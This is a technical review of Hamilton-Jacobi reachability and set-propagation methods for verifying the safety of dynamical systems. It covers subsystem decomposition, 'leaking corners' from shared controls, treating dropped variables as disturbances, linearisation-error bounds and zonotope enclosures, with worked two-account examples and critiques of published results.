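Chen and colleagues likewise found that the union matched the directly computed tube for the car. They had no such comparison for the six-dimensional quadrotor, so its published tube may omit unsafe states, although the sets for individual times are unaffected. Intersecting the two four-dimensional tubes would give a sound replacement. The ten-dimensional tube does not have this problem because its target is a goal. For goals, the union over time can err only by leaving out states from which the controller could succeed.

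Without disturbances, the options for tubes are:

| Target | Combine the subsystem tubes | Rebuild the set for each time, then take the union |
|---|---|---|
| Failure if both parts fail at once | Sound, with possible false alarms | May miss unsafe states |
| Failure if either part fails, separate controls | Exact | May miss unsafe states |
| Failure if either part fails, shared control | May miss unsafe states | May miss unsafe states |
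| Goal if both parts succeed at once, separate controls | May promise goals that are out of reach | Exact |
| Goal if either part succeeds | Exact | Exact |

For a failure that requires both parts, the two columns together bound the true tube if the subsystems share no disturbance. The union over time lies inside the true tube, and the intersection of the subsystem tubes contains it, so the analyst gets both bounds from low-dimensional computations. For the car facing along the px axis, with a horizon of 0.5, the inner bound covers an area of about 1.44 and the outer bound about 1.48, which leaves 2.6% of the outer area undecided.

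## When the pieces share one control

The decomposition theorems offer no guarantee when the parts share a control and all of them must succeed. In the two-account example, each separate analysis assumes that the transfer benefits its own account. Suppose both balances are 0.8 and the horizon is one time unit. Analyzed alone, each account has a margin of 0.8, so the rebuilt answer, the smaller of the two margins, is also 0.8. The true margin is −0.2, because the total falls from 1.6 to −0.4 and the manager can at best split it equally.

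The error depends on how far apart the balances are. Let s be the time left. The separate margins are V1 = x1 and V2 = x2, while the true margin V is the smallest of x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 − s. If the manager sends everything to the smaller account, that account stays level and the larger one falls at rate 2. The rebuilt margin is correct if the larger account still ends no lower than the smaller one, which requires a starting gap of at least 2s. With a smaller gap, the rebuilt margin is too high by s − |x1 − x2|/2, which is largest when the balances are equal.

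A manager who relied on the rebuilt margin would notice the error too late. With a correct value function, the margin never falls under the best control. If the manager keeps the two accounts equal starting from (0.8, 0.8), the rebuilt margin immediately drops at rate 1, but (0.8, 0.8) is already unsafe.

### Two combinations with dangerous errors

He and colleagues define a leaking corner as a state where the rebuilt value differs from the true one. The difference does not always change whether the state is classified as safe. At (3, 2) with one time unit left, the rebuilt value is 2 and the true value is 1.5. Both are positive, so the state is classified as safe either way. At (0.8, 0.8), the rebuilt value has the wrong sign, so the state is misclassified.

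Leaking corners arise when the controller must avoid a union of failures or reach an intersection of goals. Let J1(u) and J2(u) be the margins of the two parts under a control u. For a union of failures,

max over u of min{ J1(u), J2(u) } ≤ min{ max over u of J1(u), max over u of J2(u) }.

The left side is the true margin, and the right side is the rebuilt margin, where each part can have its own u. The rebuilt margin can therefore be too high but never too low, so the analyst may call an unsafe state safe.

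For goals, the value is zero or negative where the controller can succeed, so the controller minimises it:

min over u of max{ J1(u), J2(u) } ≥ max{ min over u of J1(u), min over u of J2(u) }.

Here any error in the rebuilt value makes it too low, and the analyst may promise a goal that cannot be reached. Both errors are unsafe.

The moving point in He and colleagues' example, whose total speed is at most 1, shows why the name "corner" fits. Its goal is a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. From (1.2, 1.2), each coordinate has to change by 0.2, which takes 0.2 time units if the point devotes all its speed to that coordinate. But the straight-line distance to the square is 0.283, so the point cannot arrive in that time. The rebuilt set for 0.2 time units is a larger square with sharp corners. The true set has rounded corners, so the rebuilt set wrongly includes the states in the gap between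 the two, from which the point cannot reach the goal in time.

### Looking for a control that suits both parts

In *Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019) try to remove these errors while keeping the lower-dimensional computations. The same conflict can arise without any decomposition, as He and colleagues point out. A car may be able to reach a goal or avoid an obstacle, but not both. Intersecting the sets of states from which each is possible then gives a wrong answer, even if the analyst computed both sets on the full model.

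In 2023, He, Gong, Chen and Herbert proposed a check based on admissible control sets. A subsystem's admissible control set contains the controls with which it can still achieve its computed value. If the two subsystems' sets overlap in the shared control throughout the trajectory, one controller can satisfy both subsystems.

In the two-account example, suppose each account only has to stay positive. Starting from balances of (1.5, 0.7), the total transfer to the first account must be above −0.5 to keep the first account positive and below −0.3 to keep the second positive, so any amount in between works. Starting from (0.8, 0.8), it would have to be both above 0.2 and below −0.2, which is impossible.

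*Synthesizing Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for High-Dimensional Systems* (Gong, Jeong and Herbert, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which admits only controls that attain the subsystem's best possible value. The first account then admits only u = 1 and the second only u = −1, so the sets never overlap, even at (3, 0.5), where the rebuilt margin is correct. Under this definition, an overlap along the whole trajectory proves that the rebuilt value is exact, but an empty overlap means only that the value may be inexact.

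Gong and colleagues apply the check to functions certifying that a controller can bring a system to rest at a chosen point. All the parts must settle there, so this is an intersection of goals. Their algorithm steps forward from a starting state, intersecting the sets of admissible controls at each step and applying a control from the overlap. If the overlap is never empty, it marks the starting state as trusted.

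For a system with three variables and 61 grid points per axis, the direct computation took 102 seconds, while solving the subsystems and running the check took 4.2 seconds in total. Each subsystem in that example also had its own input. In another three-variable example, where the only input was shared, the trusted region contained only the resting point.

For such cases, Gong and colleagues add the two subsystem functions instead of taking the larger one. The sum is a valid certificate throughout a region if every state there has a control that makes both functions shrink at the required rate. That control does not have to be optimal for either subsystem over the whole horizon. The sum then proves that the system can settle, but it no longer gives the exact value.

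### Recomputing where the two values are close

The method that He and colleagues presented in 2025 compares values instead of control sets. Suppose the controller must avoid a union of failures and V1 is at least V2, so part 2 has the smaller margin. The analyst gives part 2 its best control and works out the margin W1 that part 1 gets under the same shared control. If W1 is at least V2, one control achieves the rebuilt margin, which is therefore correct. Otherwise the method flags the state. This amounts to flagging a state if

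|V1 − V2| < Δ, where Δ = V1 − W1.

In the two-account example, W1 = x1 − 2s when the second account has the smaller balance, so Δ = 2s. The test flags exactly the states where the gap between the balances is less than 2s, which are all the leaking corners.

In general Δ varies from state to state, and calculating it everywhere would take extra work. He and colleagues use a single constant in each experiment. A constant that is too small misses some leaking corners, so they combine the test with an update that spreads outward:

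1. At each time step, the algorithm recomputes the flagged grid points from the full-dimensional equation, using the values already corrected at the previous step.
2. If a recomputed value differs from the rebuilt one, the algorithm adds the neighbouring points to a queue.
3. It recomputes the queued points in the same way and continues until the new values agree with the rebuilt ones.
4. All the other points keep their rebuilt values.

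This works only if the update starts somewhere in every affected region. He and colleagues assume that the leaking corners form a finite number of connected regions and that each region contains a state where V1 = V2. Any positive threshold flags such a state, and the update can then spread through the rest of the region. On a grid, the threshold must also be large enough to catch a grid point near that state. The two-account example meets the assumption because its leaking corners form one band around the line x1 = x2. The analyst has to check the assumption for any other system, since an unflagged region would keep its errors.

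The equation they solve also scores only the final moment, so an analyst who needs a tube would have to extend the method.

The experiments compare the results with a direct solution on the full grid and count values as different if they are more than 0.001 apart.

| Test | Wrong points before repair | Wrong points after repair | Direct solution | Decomposition and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, 2D, one step | 200 | 0 | 0.033 s | 0.002 s |
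| Moving point, 2D, ten steps | 1,344 | 0 | 0.336 s | 0.166 s |
| Quadrotor, 6D, one step | 3.89 million | 0 | Not reported | 49.6 s |

After one step in two dimensions, the test flagged the 201 points on the two diagonals of the 101-by-101 grid. Of these, only the centre did not need to be flagged. After ten steps, the test flagged only 1,001 points, and the spreading update corrected the rest.

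Most of the points it missed were not true leaking corners. In an exact solution, a point can be a leaking corner only if its distances from the two axes differ by less than 0.2, and only 985 grid points meet that condition. At least 359 of the 1,344 differences must therefore come from the grid solver, whose smoothing spreads errors into neighbouring cells. The spreading update also reproduced these numerical effects.

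The six-dimensional result is weaker evidence than the table suggests. It shows that the update can reproduce a full-grid solution in six dimensions, but not that it can repair incompatible controls there. The quadrotor fails if either its horizontal or its vertical position reaches zero. A thrust of at most 1 can shift a position by no more than 0.0002 in a single step of 0.02 time units, so incompatible controls cannot explain differences of up to 0.04 between the rebuilt values and the direct solution. The differences appear to come from the kink in the failure margin where the two positions are equal. A solver that estimates the slope at the kink by averaging the slopes on either side would produce 3,889,620 differences with an average of 0.000697 over the grid, which matches the 3.89 million and 0.000697 that He and colleagues report. At these points the rebuilt values were closer to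 the truth than the direct solution.

### What the repair costs

In the quadrotor example, the repair took about 20 times as long as the decomposition. For a horizon of 0.02, the decomposition took 2.4 seconds and the repair took 47.1. For 0.06 they took 6.8 and 157.4 seconds, and for 0.1 they took 11.8 and 250.8. Part of the gap is due to software, because the repair ran as unparallelised Python code and the decomposition used a highly parallel solver.

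Better code would not remove the exponential growth. The states where V1 = V2 usually form a surface with one dimension fewer than the state space. With k grid points per axis, a layer one cell thick around that surface contains about k^(n−1) points. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, whose grid has 21 points per axis, the layer contains about 4 million points. With 50 points per axis it would contain 312 million, and in ten dimensions about 2 quadrillion. The published algorithm also stores the value function on the full grid, which would take 125 gigabytes for the quadrotor with 50 points per axis.

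The affected band widens as the horizon grows. If the two balances lie between 0 and 2, the band covers 19% of the square for a horizon of 0.1 and practically all of it for a horizon of 1. The repair then recomputes almost everything, so decomposition saves no computation. Similarly, for the moving point, decomposition and repair were about 16 times as fast as the direct solution after one step, but only twice as fast after ten.

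Shifting the safety threshold by the largest possible error takes less computation. In the two-account example with a horizon of 1, that error is 1. This method is sound, but it certifies no more states than fixing the transfer at zero in advance.

### Checking the direction of error in a compound task

Leaking corners are harder to spot when a task combines many conditions. *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson et al., 2024) presents an automatic check for them. The task is written as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "and", "not", "always" and "until". A temporal logic tree breaks the formula into parts and assigns each part the set of states from which a controller can satisfy it. As with any goal, the final set must be an under-approximation.

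The algorithm labels each set as exact, an over-approximation or an under-approximation, and works up from the leaves of the tree.

| Operator | Computation | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Not | Complement | Reversed; exact stays exact |
| Or | Union | Unchanged if the labels agree; an exact set takes the other's label; opposite directions are invalid |
| And | Intersection | Over-approximation, or invalid if either set is an under-approximation |
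| Until, always | Reachability analysis | Valid only if the solver's direction matches the label of its input |

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the top of the tree is an under-approximation, a suitable controller exists. The row for "and" accounts for leaking corners. In the two-account example, the task "always x1 > 0, and always x2 > 0" intersects two sets that may need different transfers. Even if both sets are exact, their intersection gets the label "over-approximation", so the task fails the check.

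The analyst can instead write "always (x1 > 0 and x2 > 0)". Both conditions now apply to the same state at the same moment, so their intersection is exact. The algorithm as printed would still label it an over-approximation, so the analyst has to enter the two conditions as a single set at a leaf. The "always" computation then has to include both accounts, which loses the saving from the split.

The check does not repair the faults it finds. Jiang and colleagues mention two possible remedies: assumptions that make the intersection exact, such as one set containing the other, or a correction after the intersection, which they leave to future work. Their own example avoids the conflict at the top level because a car with five state variables can reach a parking space by either the left or the right side of a car park, and "or" causes no leaking corners. Building the tree for a 30-second horizon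 took 65 seconds, and computing the permitted controls during the drive took 18 milliseconds on average.

An analyst can run a label check first because it needs no reachability computation. *pyspect* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues, 2025) describes a software toolbox that determines the direction of each approximation in advance and checks whether the chosen solver supports it. This check matters because solvers can treat the same formula differently. For example, the toolbox's Hamilton–Jacobi solver derives "always" from "not eventually not", while another solver builds it from repeated single steps.

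If one part of a task follows another, the analyst can avoid the intersection. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a method, originally for problems without a disturbance, that solves the later part first and uses its value function to define a time-varying target for the earlier part. If a robot must collect a package and then deliver it, the analyst solves the delivery first. Collecting the package then counts as success only at states and times from which the robot can still deliver it. This removes the conflict between the two parts, but it does not by itself reduce the number of state variables in either computation.

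## Cutting a coupling by treating the missing variable as a disturbance

The two-aircraft game does not split into self-contained subsystems. An analyst can still solve a smaller problem by dropping the relative heading and assuming that, at every moment, it takes whatever value is worst for the evader. The true heading is always among the values considered, so the answer is sound, but it may contain many false alarms, depending on how much the dropped variable matters and how narrowly the analyst can bound it.

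### The reduced equation

Let y be the variables that the analyst keeps and z the ones that the analyst drops. The reduced value function W(y, t) takes the same value for every z, so its gradient in the z directions is zero, and the rate of change of z disappears from the Hamiltonian. But z itself may still appear in f_y, the rates of change of the kept variables. Mitchell and Tomlin remove this last dependence with an extra minimum:

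H_red(y, p) = max over u of min over d and z of p · f_y(y, z, u, d).

Here p is the gradient of W, and z ranges over a set of possible values. In the reduced problem, z acts as part of the disturbance, so the failure margin is the smallest l(y, z) over all z in that set.

Minimizing over the missing variable can only lower the Hamiltonian. Because the solver works backward in time, a lower Hamiltonian gives a lower value function, which errs on the safe side when the target set represents failure. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (Sutavani and Vaidya, 2026) uses the same comparison between Hamiltonians and value functions to turn upper and lower bounds on a Hamiltonian into outer and inner bounds on a reachable set.

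For any true trajectory, the disturbance in the reduced model can match the value of z at every moment. The kept variables then move exactly as they do in the full system, so every true trajectory remains possible. A control that avoids failure for every choice of z therefore avoids it for the real one. The reduced model also contains trajectories on which z jumps instantly from one extreme to the other, and these can cause false alarms.

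### Two accounts with a hostile transfer

In the two-account example, the coupling comes from the transfer rate u. Suppose the analyst examines the first account alone and treats the transfer as hostile. The worst rate is u = −1, which makes the balance fall at rate 2, so over a horizon of 1 the balance must start above 2. For the second account the worst rate is u = 1, and the same condition follows. The analysis certifies the states with

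x1 > 2 and x2 > 2.

This is sound because both accounts stay safe whatever the manager does. But it is much stricter than the true condition, which requires only that both balances are positive and their sum exceeds 2. If the balances range from 0 to 4, the hostile analysis certifies 29% of the safe area, while an analysis that assumes no transfers certifies 64%.

The two analyses assume incompatible transfers, as at the leaking corners, but here each analysis assumes a transfer that harms its own account, so the error only makes the safety requirement stricter than necessary. A narrower range of transfer rates makes the requirement less strict. If the manager never transfers at a rate above 0.2 in either direction, each balance only has to exceed 1.2.

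### Representation error and jumping variables

A reduced analysis can be conservative even if the reduced equation introduces no error, because a back-projected set cannot depend on the dropped variable. The jumps in z are a separate source of error. Mitchell and Tomlin's two experiments show the difference.

In the two-aircraft game they kept the relative position and dropped the heading. Written out, the reduced Hamiltonian is

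H_red = −v·p1 − v·√(p1² + p2²) + |p1·x2 − p2·x1|.

The second term comes from the worst heading and the third from the evader's best turn. The pursuer's turn rate no longer appears because the pursuer can now fly in any direction at any moment.

This two-dimensional computation took less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for the full game on a coarser grid. The result matched the projection of the true unsafe set to within the grid's resolution, so the jumps added no visible error. This is probably because an optimal pursuer flies in a straight line, so one that starts on the right heading gains nothing from being able to change heading instantly.

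The back-projection was nevertheless much larger than the true set. Suppose the pursuer is 10 units directly ahead of the evader. The state is safe if both aircraft have the same heading, but if they are flying towards each other, they come within the collision distance of 5 in less than 0.6 time units, whatever the evader does. The projection stores only one answer per position, so it marks both states as unsafe, and a better equation in the same two position coordinates could not fix this.

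In the second experiment, a ball of radius 0.3 rotates about the x3 axis once every two time units, with its centre 0.55 from the axis. There are no inputs. Mitchell and Tomlin tracked the ball's shadows on the three coordinate planes and intersected the three prisms. Before the ball moves, this intersection already has 12% more volume than the ball, entirely because of representation error.

The shadow on the (x1, x2) plane stays a circle because the missing x3 has no effect on the rotation. The other two planes each lack a coordinate that drives the motion, so after half a turn their circular shadows have grown into squares. The intersection is then a cylinder with 50% more volume than the ball. The excess volume grows from 12% to 50% because the missing coordinates are allowed to jump.

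### Choosing what to keep

The growth would have been worse without clipping, a step in which Mitchell and Tomlin cut away any part of one projection that another projection rules out. Clipping lets one good plane limit the growth in the poor ones, as the (x1, x2) plane did for the other two in the rotation example.

They then tilted the axis of rotation by 45 degrees and kept the same three planes. Each plane now lacked a coordinate that affected the motion within it, so no projection could limit the growth of the others. The enclosure became much larger, although only the tilt had changed. Adding a plane perpendicular to the new axis would restore a projection that stays circular.

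Planes therefore do not have to follow the original coordinate axes. Mitchell and Tomlin also suggest using projections of different dimensions, and planes that change over time. A good projection keeps together the variables that strongly affect each other and drops variables with little influence or a narrow range.

Keeping one more variable can also tighten the result with little extra computation. In *Computation of an Over-Approximation of the Backward Reachable Set*, Stipanović, Hwang and Tomlin rewrote the aircraft game as a linear model with two relative positions and two relative velocities. They first split it into a position subsystem and a velocity subsystem, treating the velocities as a bounded disturbance on the positions. The computation took 0.2 seconds using flat-sided sets instead of a grid. A three-variable subsystem gave a visibly tighter set in 0.31 seconds. The exact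 computation had taken about 15 minutes, though on a different computer.

### Fixed ranges

The simplest range for a missing variable is a fixed interval. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, prove that this preserves the guarantee when the system must reach a goal. The missing variable is treated as a disturbance chosen to keep the system from the goal, so the reduced Hamiltonian has an extra maximum and the computed set of states that can reach the goal is an under-approximation. A control that reaches the goal for every allowed history of the missing variable also reaches it for the true history.

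The proof assumes that the true variable stays within the interval. For a goal, if the variable leaves the interval, the controller faces motion that the analysis did not consider, and the guarantee may fail. For a failure set, the interval only has to cover the values that occur on trajectories leading to failure.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft with two position coordinates (px and py), a heading, and a speed between 6 and 12 metres per second. The aircraft had to reach a square 4 metres wide. One subsystem kept px and the heading and treated the speed as a disturbance, while the other kept py and the speed and treated the heading as a disturbance. Because the heading in the second subsystem can take any value, the disturbance can reverse the aircraft's motion at any moment, so the aircraft is guaranteed to reach the square from very few states.

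Dividing the heading and speed ranges into sections and solving the problem separately for each combination reduces this effect. Smaller sections weaken the disturbance, but the aircraft must also stay within its section for the whole horizon, which rules out many useful manoeuvres. The best result came from 16 heading sections and 2 speed sections, but it found only 21.7% of the true goal set's volume. Using 32 of each was worse.

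With 100 grid points per axis, the full computation took 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes of memory. The reduced one took 50 seconds and 625 megabytes, plus 36 seconds and 6.75 gigabytes to rebuild the four-dimensional function. But it misses almost four-fifths of the states from which the aircraft could reach its goal.

### Ranges that depend on the state

A fixed interval for z is wider than necessary if the other projections already rule out some of its values at a given y and time. Mitchell and Tomlin therefore take the range of z from the current intersection of all the projections, slightly enlarged so that it is never empty on the grid. They conjectured, but could not prove, that the result always contains the true unsafe set.

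The limits on the disturbance now change with the state and time, but the theorem linking the game to its equation assumes constant limits. A proof would first have to show that the equation still solves the game, and then that the error approximate sets introduce into the range cannot feed back and make those sets too small.

Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, develop the idea into a general procedure. They draw a graph with an arrow from one variable to another if the first variable's rate of change depends on the second. Their main example is a chain:

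dz1/dt = z2 + d, dz2/dt = z3, dz3/dt = z4, dz4/dt = u.

A self-contained subsystem that includes z1 must include all four variables, so an exact split does not reduce the problem's dimension. Li and Chen use the overlapping pairs (z1, z2), (z2, z3) and (z3, z4). The first pair lacks z3, so at each time step the solver looks up which values of z3 lie in the second pair's unsafe tube for the given z2, and treats z3 as a disturbance within that range. The solver finds the range of z4 for the second pair from the third pair in the same way.

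The chain took 2.5 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for the full computation, and the resulting tube was only slightly larger than the true one. A six-dimensional car model, split into subsystems of two or three variables, took 17 minutes but had no full solution to compare it with. The failure set has to be an intersection because the subsystems share controls.

Li and Chen also offer a proof that each reduced value function is at most the true one at every state. They work backward one step at a time, arguing that each reduced Hamiltonian is at most the full one. However, the minimum covers only values of the missing variable inside the range, so the reduced Hamiltonian can be larger than the full one at a state whose missing variable lies outside it.

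A shorter chain shows that the stated inequality can fail. Let dz1/dt = z2, dz2/dt = z3 and dz3/dt = 0, with a time horizon of 1. Failure means z1 ≤ 0 and |z3| ≤ 1, so the margin is max{z1, |z3| − 1}. The subsystems are (z1, z2) and (z2, z3), and the second limits z3 to values between −1 and 1. From the state (2, 0, −2), z1 falls to 1 and the true margin is 1. In the first subsystem, z3 is a disturbance that cannot go below −1, so z1 falls only to 1.5 and the computed margin is 1.5, higher than the true margin.

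Both margins are positive, so this state is still classified correctly. There is also good reason to expect the unsafe set itself to be sound. A trajectory heading for an unavoidable failure stays inside the true unsafe tube until it fails, so if the other subsystems' tubes contain the true one, the missing variable stays within the range they supply. This is Mitchell and Tomlin's original argument about trajectories. Neither it nor Li and Chen's proof establishes whether the equation with state-dependent limits solves the reduced game.

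An analyst who needs a complete proof can get one by accepting a looser bound. The analyst first computes a sound tube for the other subsystem using fixed ranges, then takes the smallest and largest values of the missing variable anywhere in that tube as a new fixed range for the whole horizon. The missing variable stays within this range along every trajectory that leads to failure, and the standard theorem applies because the limits are constant.

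### Choosing coordinates for a linear system

For a linear model, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, matrix algebra can find suitable coordinates. Kaynama and Oishi (2010), in *Complexity Reduction Through a Schur-Based Decomposition for Reachability Analysis*, begin with a rotation of the coordinates, known as the real Schur form, after which one group of variables, z2, evolves without any influence from the other group, z1. A second change of coordinates tries to remove the influence of z2 on z1. It requires a matrix X that satisfies

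A11·X − X·A22 + A12 = 0,

where A11 and A22 describe the motion within each group and A12 describes the coupling. If a solution exists, the coupling disappears. Otherwise the method makes the left side as small as possible and treats what remains as a disturbance. Its size is at most the norm of the remaining matrix times the largest z2 in the second subsystem's tube, which is a fixed range of the kind just described.

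If the two groups share a control, Kaynama and Oishi choose X so that the control has no direct effect on z1. The control then appears directly in only one subsystem, so the two analyses cannot use incompatible controls. This additional condition on X makes the coupling stronger.

| Example | Full computation | Split computation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-variable test system | 5,824 s | 22.9 s |
| Boeing 747 pitch and speed, four variables | 28,547 s | 54.6 s |
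| Unstable system, four variables | 1,742 s | 2.8 s |
| Distillation column, eight variables | Too expensive | 94.3 s |

In the unstable example, one of the two subsystems needs no computation, because its unsafe tube provably never grows beyond its failure set.

These tests leave out the error from projecting the failure set onto the subsystems, because Kaynama and Oishi define each failure set to have a convenient shape in the new coordinates. A real specification, such as a limit on pitch angle, is usually tilted in those coordinates, so projecting it enlarges it.

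Kaynama and Oishi also make a mistake in describing the distillation result. A state fails if any coordinate in any group of four transformed variables exceeds 20 in absolute value, so the overall unsafe set must be the union of the subsystems' unsafe sets. They write that it is the intersection, which would leave out states that fail in only one subsystem.

### Treating linearisation error as a disturbance

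The same device can replace a nonlinear model with a linear one. For linear systems, the Hopf formula gives the value function at a single state by optimising over a list of n numbers, without a grid. Researchers have used it on problems with up to 4,096 dimensions. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, write the true motion as

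f(x, u, d) = ℓ(x, u, d) + ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ δ,

where ℓ is a linear model and ε is its error. They let the error take its worst value at every moment. For a failure set this lowers the linear model's Hamiltonian by δ‖p‖, so the computed unsafe set grows.

The bound δ only has to hold on trajectories that could end in the target under some combination of inputs. Fast enclosure methods can over-approximate the region these trajectories cover, and the analyst then bounds the error within that region. The proof follows the earlier pattern, because the artificial disturbance can reproduce the true error exactly along any such trajectory. If the analyst only samples the error to estimate δ, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

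A single δ for the whole horizon is often too large, because the possible trajectories are close together near the target and spread out further back in time. Sharpless and colleagues therefore let the bound vary with time. They can tighten it further by setting the control to zero when they compute the region, because the control only makes failure harder to reach. On a two-dimensional oscillator, the resulting sets were conservative compared with a grid solution but much tighter than the plain enclosure.

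Sharpless and colleagues' largest example has one evader and five pursuers, with 15 relative coordinates. The formula took 0.15 seconds and gave a positive margin, although the enclosure method had found that capture was possible. They conclude that the evader can escape. The theorem about linearisation error does not support this conclusion, for two reasons.

The analysis computes a margin for each pursuer and takes the smallest. This can create leaking corners, because the evader can make only one turn at a time and the turn that avoids one pursuer may not avoid another. The analysis also checks each end time separately, which allows a different plan for each. The positive margin therefore shows only that the evader can avoid any one pursuer at any one chosen time. The evader escaped all five pursuers in simulation, but that was a single run. The example is also weak evidence that the method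 scales to 15 dimensions, since each pursuer's three coordinates form a self-contained subsystem that a grid solver could handle.

The method's main weakness is that it needs a large δ for strongly nonlinear systems or long horizons. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *State-Augmented Linear Games with Antagonistic Error for High-Dimensional, Nonlinear Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, address this by adding variables instead of dropping them. The new variables are functions of the old ones, such as squares or products, and a linear model in the larger space can fit the true motion more closely. The Hopf formula keeps the computation manageable despite the extra dimensions, and the remaining error again acts as a disturbance. They prove that the result is conservative for both goals and failures, and demonstrate it on two small systems.

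*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) applies the idea forward in time. A proved enclosure of the state at one step bounds the linearisation error at that step, and that bound gives a proved enclosure at the next step.

Sutavani and Vaidya change the coordinates so that the motion without inputs becomes exactly linear. They then place constant upper and lower bounds on the effect of the inputs, which still varies from state to state. These bounds hold only in the region where the analyst has established them.

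Sutavani and Vaidya's method also depends on how well the optimiser works. The Hopf formula takes the largest value over all candidate gradients, so a search that stops too early returns a value that is too low. For a failure set, this error only adds false alarms. For a goal, which is the case they study, it can wrongly classify a state as one from which the controller is guaranteed to succeed. They therefore treat the computed value as a numerical approximation unless the analyst can certify that the search found the global optimum.

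## Enclosing reachable sets in simple shapes

The fast enclosure methods that Sharpless and colleagues used to bound a linearisation error are forms of set propagation. A set propagation tool starts with a simple shape that contains every possible initial state. It computes where one time step takes the whole shape, encloses the result in another simple shape, and repeats. Together, the shapes over-approximate the forward tube under every possible input, so if none of them touches a failure state, the system is safe. A shape can also take far less memory than a grid. For example, a box in 1,000 dimensions needs 2,000 numbers.

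### One step with a whole set

For a linear model, dx/dt = Ax plus an uncertain input, one step has the form

X(k+1) = Φ X(k) ⊕ V.

The matrix Φ = e^(Aδ) moves any state forward by one time step δ, and V contains everything the input can add during that step. The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other.

This formula alone covers only the moments at the end of each step. To cover the time in between, tools such as the one described in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) take the convex hull of the initial set and its image after one step, then enlarge it by a bound on how far a trajectory can curve away from a straight line. If a point rotates by 45 degrees per step, its path bulges beyond the straight line between its endpoints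 by up to 7.6% of the radius. Discrete-time tools skip the enlargement and can miss a failure between steps.

Many tools use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, g1 to gm, and contains every point

c + α1·g1 + … + αm·gm, with each α between −1 and 1.

The tool applies a matrix exactly by multiplying the centre and each generator by it. It also computes Minkowski sums exactly, by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators.

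Suppose nobody controls the transfers in the two-account example, and their rate can take any value between −1 and 1 at any moment. Both balances start within 0.1 of 3, so the initial zonotope has centre (3, 3) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). After one time unit the centre is (2, 2), and the transfers have added the generator (1, −1). The lowest possible balance is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, so both accounts stay positive. The zonotope also captures that transfers do not change the total, which is now between 3.8 and 4.2.

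The list of generators grows with every new input, so tools shorten it from time to time. Suppose an uncertain payment also moves both balances together by up to 0.05, which adds the generator (0.05, 0.05). A tool can shorten the list by keeping the long generator (1, −1) and enclosing the three short ones in a box. Adding up their absolute values in each coordinate gives the box's generators, (0.15, 0) and (0, 0.15). The set's area grows only from 1.28 to 1.29. Enclosing all four generators in a box would increase the area to 5.29 and widen the range of the total from 3.7–4.3 to 1.7–6.3.

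### Comparing the shapes

An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and a polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A support function describes a convex set X by how far it extends in each direction ℓ:

ρ(ℓ) = the largest value of ℓ · x over all x in X.

The support function of ΦX in direction ℓ equals that of X in direction Φᵀℓ, and the support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the two sets' support functions. A tool can therefore calculate exact bounds in a few chosen directions without constructing the set.

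Taylor models are designed for nonlinear systems. They express the current state as a polynomial in the initial deviations, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. This preserves relationships that interval arithmetic loses. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, while a Taylor model gives 0.

The complexity estimates in this table come from Bogomolov and colleagues. n is the dimension, and L is the computation needed to evaluate the initial set's support function once.

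| Shape | Linear map | Minkowski sum with an input set of the same kind | Where slack enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Needs a new enclosure | Exact | Every map that mixes variables |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Needs a new enclosure | Every added input |
| Polyhedron with m inequalities | Exact, cost mn² + n³ | Exact, cost 2^n | Shortening the list of inequalities |
| Zonotope with m generators | Exact, cost mn² | Exact, cost n | Reducing generators, intersections |
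| Support function in m directions | Exact in those directions, cost mn²L | Exact in those directions, cost mL | Between the chosen directions |
| Taylor model | Exact for the polynomial but not the interval | Exact | Polynomial terms above the chosen order |

A box can also keep more information if the analyst adds redundant variables. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) presents a method that applies interval arithmetic to a longer list of variables, each a fixed combination of the original ones, and then refines the result. In the two-account example, the total could be a third variable, and its interval would stay narrow.

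### The wrapping effect

Small enclosure errors can compound. Suppose a square rotates about its centre, and after each rotation by an angle a the tool encloses it in a new upright square. Each enclosure multiplies the width by

|cos a| + |sin a|.

For 45-degree steps this factor is √2, so one full turn of eight steps makes the square 16 times as wide. For 1-degree steps the factor is 1.0173, but a full turn takes 360 steps and makes the square about 480 times as wide. As the steps shrink towards zero, the growth per turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535. The true square returns to where it started, at its original size. Each enclosure is the smallest upright square possible, but the next step also rotates the empty corners it added, so the next enclosure has to cover them too. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

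One remedy is to delay the enclosure. Bogomolov and colleagues use the non-recursive form

X(k) = Φ^k X(0) ⊕ W(k), with W(k+1) = W(k) ⊕ Φ^k V,

where W(k) collects the effects of the inputs and W(0) contains only the origin. The tool now encloses the original square afresh at each step, after rotating it by the full angle so far. The result is never more than √2 times too wide and is exact after a full turn. The tool encloses each input contribution once and never transforms it again. This requires the set V to be the same at every step, although the input itself can vary within V. If V changes, their method transforms the earlier enclosures again, and wrapping returns.

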